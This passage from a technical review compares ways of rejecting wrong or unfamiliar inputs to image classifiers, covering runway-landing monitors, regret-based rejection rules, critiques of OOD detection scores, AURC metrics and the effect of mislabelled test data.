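Each monitor is designed to detect a different cause of failure, but Dario and colleagues score all three by whether the network's output was right. They count an output as wrong if the network misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports one that isn't there. The table gives results for 2,212 synthetic test images. The first three numeric columns are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

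| Monitors | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design range | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject 41% of all images and catch 48% of the wrong outputs, whereas rejecting 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the wrong outputs. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another, but on these images only the feature monitor is clearly better than chance. This is a good reason to score every monitor by correctness, since testing how well the first two recognize unusual inputs would not have revealed the problem.

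The results on corrupted images favour keeping the monitors separate. Under the strongest random noise, the network gets 82% of the images wrong. The image-statistics monitor rejects all of them, while the feature monitor catches only 6% of the wrong outputs. In medium fog, the network is still right on 74% of the images, and the image-statistics monitor rejects 79% of them. The error rate among rejected images is about the same as among all images, so the monitor is detecting fog rather than errors. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are fairly rare.

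One reason to label errors and unfamiliar inputs separately is that a score from inside the network can't distinguish them on its own. An unusual value could mean that the picture is strange or that the network has misread an ordinary one.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use Guérin and colleagues' term "out-of-model-scope" but define it differently. They call a picture out of scope if the network's representation lacks the features needed to locate the runway's corners, whether or not the output is wrong. They start from guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor a system's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

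To check for these features, Valentin and colleagues broke the network's representation down into 512 recurring patterns. A simple classifier based on which of about 34 patterns were present could tell crops with a runway from crops without one, with an AUROC of 96%. However, detecting a runway does not ensure that the network locates it accurately. On half of the test images, the network's average error was more than about 1.9 pixels, and they note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Their monitor may therefore accept pictures on which the output is not accurate enough to use. They present it as an addition to other monitors.

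### The case for two labels

What to do with a rejected picture depends on why the detector rejected it. If photos of foxes keep arriving, the owner of the pet classifier may want to collect more of them and add a fox class. The ambiguous cat needs someone who can tell a Ragdoll from a Birman. Mixing the two groups wastes the cat expert's time on foxes and puts cats that already belong to a class among the candidates for new classes.

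The first decision is always whether to use the prediction, and the cause of an error matters only afterwards. But a single label can hide a detector's weaknesses. Suppose a test contains 200 misclassified pets and 50 foxes. One detector rejects 160 of the pets and 10 of the foxes, and another rejects 100 of the pets and 45 of the foxes. The first looks better because it catches 170 of the 250 wrong predictions and the second only 145, yet the first accepts four out of five foxes. Reporting the two groups separately, as Averly and Chao do, exposes this weakness without changing which inputs the detector should accept.

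Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make a more general argument that different decisions need different scores. They split the chance of error $e(x)$ into two parts,

$$e(x) = b(x) + d(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the chance of error that even the best possible classifier would have, and $d(x)$ is the extra chance that comes from this classifier's imperfections, which they call the regret. The ambiguous cat might have a $b$ of 0.45 and a $d$ of 0. A photo of a Ragdoll kitten might have a $b$ of 0.05 and a $d$ of 0.40, because the classifier has seen few kittens. Both have a 45% chance of error, so a detector that minimizes errors should treat them alike. But more training data would help only with the kitten.

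They prove that a detector that has to limit both errors and regret should reject inputs for which

$$(1-\lambda)\,b(x) + \lambda\,d(x)$$

is above a threshold, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. At ½ this is the usual rule for avoiding errors, and at 1 only the regret counts. The density ratio, the best score for OOD detection, doesn't depend on the classifier's errors at all.

Paplhám and colleagues also compared 14 methods for estimating uncertainty on datasets where several people had labelled each picture, so the spread of labels showed how ambiguous the picture was. The methods ranked largely differently for regret than for OOD detection, and some near the top on one task were near the bottom on another. They conclude that researchers should state which decision a score is meant to support.

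This supports separate labels, but not necessarily the usual ID and OOD. The kitten is an ID input, yet the right response is to collect more data, as it would be for an unfamiliar class. A label that only separates ID from OOD inputs would lead to the wrong response.

### Whether classifier scores measure unfamiliarity

Separate labels are useful only if a detector can assign them correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a detector built on an ordinary classifier generally can't. Scores computed from logits measure the classifier's uncertainty among the known classes, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

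In one experiment, a network learned to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Another experiment used ImageNet pictures that could correctly have several labels, such as pictures with two objects. Classifiers are unsure about these ID pictures, and logit-based scores distinguished them from Yang and colleagues' new-class pictures with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures are OOD, but they received about the same scores as ID pictures. A detector can therefore do well on an OOD benchmark merely by rejecting hard pictures, if most of the OOD pictures are hard and most of the ID ones are easy.

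Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies help:

- **Better use of the features.** Keeping only the features that best separated ID from OOD pictures raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those features required OOD data, and the best choice for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.
- **Larger models.** Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier that had seen both ID and OOD features fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on Yang and colleagues' pictures.
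- **Training on outliers.** Outlier Exposure improved detection on most new-class datasets, but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for everything else.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

Yang and colleagues provide further evidence that these scores don't mainly reflect whether a class is unfamiliar. Averaged over 13 networks, sketches of known classes scored higher than photographs of new classes in only 46% of pairs with MSP, 40% with energy and 32% with ViM, so all three tended to rate the sketches as less familiar. Even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing that could make a picture familiar, the scores tended to mark blurred pictures as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

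Not all of the failures count against using the same scores to reject wrong predictions. Rejecting a picture because the classifier is unsure of its class is often sensible, wherever the picture came from. But accepting a dog that looks like a cat to the network is a mistake under either view, and rejecting a picture with several correct labels can discard a correct prediction.

Second, part of the measured failure comes from the choice of threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues report that logit-based scores accept more than 60% of OOD pictures on average, apparently at the usual all-ID threshold. The correct-only threshold lowers this share, but MSP still accepted about half of the OOD pictures on the standard ResNet-50.

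A third reply is that some poor results come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but they were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing them from training raised the AUROC to 91.1%. However, a check for the same fault across 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pair rather than to OOD data in the training set. Such faults are therefore unlikely to explain most of Li, Lu and colleagues' results, and Balachandran calls the two findings complementary.

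*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the argument and cites it to explain why OOD detection is not an appropriate test of its method, which estimates uncertainty about labels. The argument is also consistent with Franc and colleagues' proof that ID data alone can't identify the best detector. It seems stronger as a criticism of the name "OOD detector" than as a reason to stop using these scores. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that an extra class can work when its training examples resemble later OOD inputs, but they think expecting this resemblance is often unrealistic.

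### Comparing detectors on different classifiers

If a detector should reject every wrong prediction, the correct decision on an image depends on the classifier. The detector would have to accept a Ragdoll photo when one classifier labels it correctly and reject the same photo when another gets it wrong, whereas a photo of a car is out-of-distribution (OOD) for both. A test that gives misclassified and OOD inputs the same label therefore changes whenever the classifier does, which makes results hard to compare.

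Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC partly because a worse classifier can appear to have a better detector. Suppose two classifiers each label ten pets, and their detectors rank the pets in the same order. Classifier A makes one mistake. Classifier B makes the same mistake and two more, on the two pets with the lowest scores. The table lists the pets from highest score to lowest, with ✓ for a right prediction and ✗ for a wrong one.

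| Classifier | Predictions in order of score | AUROC for errors | AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓✓✓✓✓✓✗✓✓✓ | 67% | 0.048 | 0.42 |
| B | ✓✓✓✓✓✓✗✓✗✗ | 95% | 0.079 | 0.06 |

B's AUROC is much higher because its extra errors are easy to detect. But accepting the top eight pets gives the same result with both classifiers, and accepting more gives a worse result with B. AURC reflects this. If a right prediction becomes wrong and the order stays the same, the risk rises at every level of coverage that includes that prediction and doesn't change at the others, so the AURC can't improve.

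To judge the score apart from the classifier, Paplhám and colleagues use a rescaled form of excess AURC,

$$\frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}},$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. In the example it favours B strongly. It suits the question of how well a score orders one classifier's predictions, but someone choosing a classifier and detector together needs the ordinary AURC. If every score uses the same unchanged classifier, as in Averly and Chao's comparison for each network, both versions give the same ranking.

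### When the test labels are wrong

Checking whether a prediction is correct also requires a correct label. If the label is wrong, a correct prediction can be counted as an error, as with the mislabelled Ragdoll. Yang and colleagues note that people can hardly tell ImageNet-21K's violas from its violins unless they see the two side by side. Li, Lu and colleagues note that many ImageNet pictures fit several classes but have only one official label.

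The effect depends on how many recorded errors are really right predictions and how these score. Let $q$ be the share of recorded errors that are really right, and $a_q$ the share of these that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts a share $m$ of all recorded errors, it accepts

$$\frac{m - q\,a_q}{1-q}$$

of the real ones. Suppose first that these predictions score like other right ones, so that 95% of them pass the correct-only threshold. The next table applies the formula to Averly and Chao's results for the standard ResNet-50.

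| Recorded errors that are really right | MSP | Maximum logit | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 70.7% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 88.3% |
| 30% | 47.4% | 60.3% | 87.3% |

For this classifier, 20% of recorded errors would be about 48 of every 1,000 validation images. MSP would then be noticeably better at catching errors than it appears, while GradNorm would hardly change, so correcting the labels would widen the gap between them.

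The mislabelled images may instead be mostly ambiguous ones with low scores, such as a viola that could be a violin. If they make up 20% of recorded errors and MSP accepts only 40% of them, it accepts 67.1% of the real errors. MSP then performs worse than the test suggests, because the test gives it credit for rejecting correct predictions. Without knowing which images have wrong labels, one can't tell whether the test overstates or understates MSP's performance.

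A threshold set only on correctly classified inputs is less sensitive to correct predictions that are recorded as errors in the test. If those predictions score like the other correct ones, excluding them changes neither the threshold nor the share of OOD inputs accepted.

Balachandran cites an earlier finding that more than half of the images in some widely used OOD test sets show objects from ID classes. Accepting such an image may be the right decision, but the test counts it as a mistake because the image is labelled OOD.

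### Two scores with two labels

Using two scores could in principle satisfy both sides. The system would use a prediction only if both scores passed, and would otherwise report which had failed. A user who cares only about wrong predictions could ignore which score failed, and one who collects new classes could look only at the pictures marked "unfamiliar".

Li, Sha and colleagues already use two scores in this way, but their measures don't test whether rejected inputs get the right label. DS-F1 and DS-AURC count rejecting an OOD picture of a car as fully correct, even if it passed the OOD threshold and failed only on confidence. When they changed the OOD inputs from CIFAR-10 pictures to handwritten digits, the best threshold for MSP, their confidence score, fell from 0.927 to 0.371. This suggests that the higher threshold had been rejecting OOD inputs as well as errors, so a failed confidence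 test was not a reliable sign of an ID error.

Testing the labels would require counting how many rejected OOD inputs the detector marks as unfamiliar and how many rejected errors it marks as doubtful. Scores from one classifier may do badly on such a test. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on data with wrong labels and reports that 93% of their errors on ID images were low-confidence predictions, whose energy scores overlapped those of OOD inputs. GRAM may be more suitable as the second score because it barely distinguishes errors from correct predictions. A score computed only from the input, as in the landing system, may also be more suitable. Neither would detect every new class, and each extra check rejects more correct predictions.

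The harm from a wrong label depends on what happens to the rejected pictures. If a vet looks at all of them, the harm is small, because the vet will recognize a car. If a system automatically uses pictures marked "unfamiliar" as examples of a new class, ambiguous Ragdolls with that label would go into the next training set as something other than cats.
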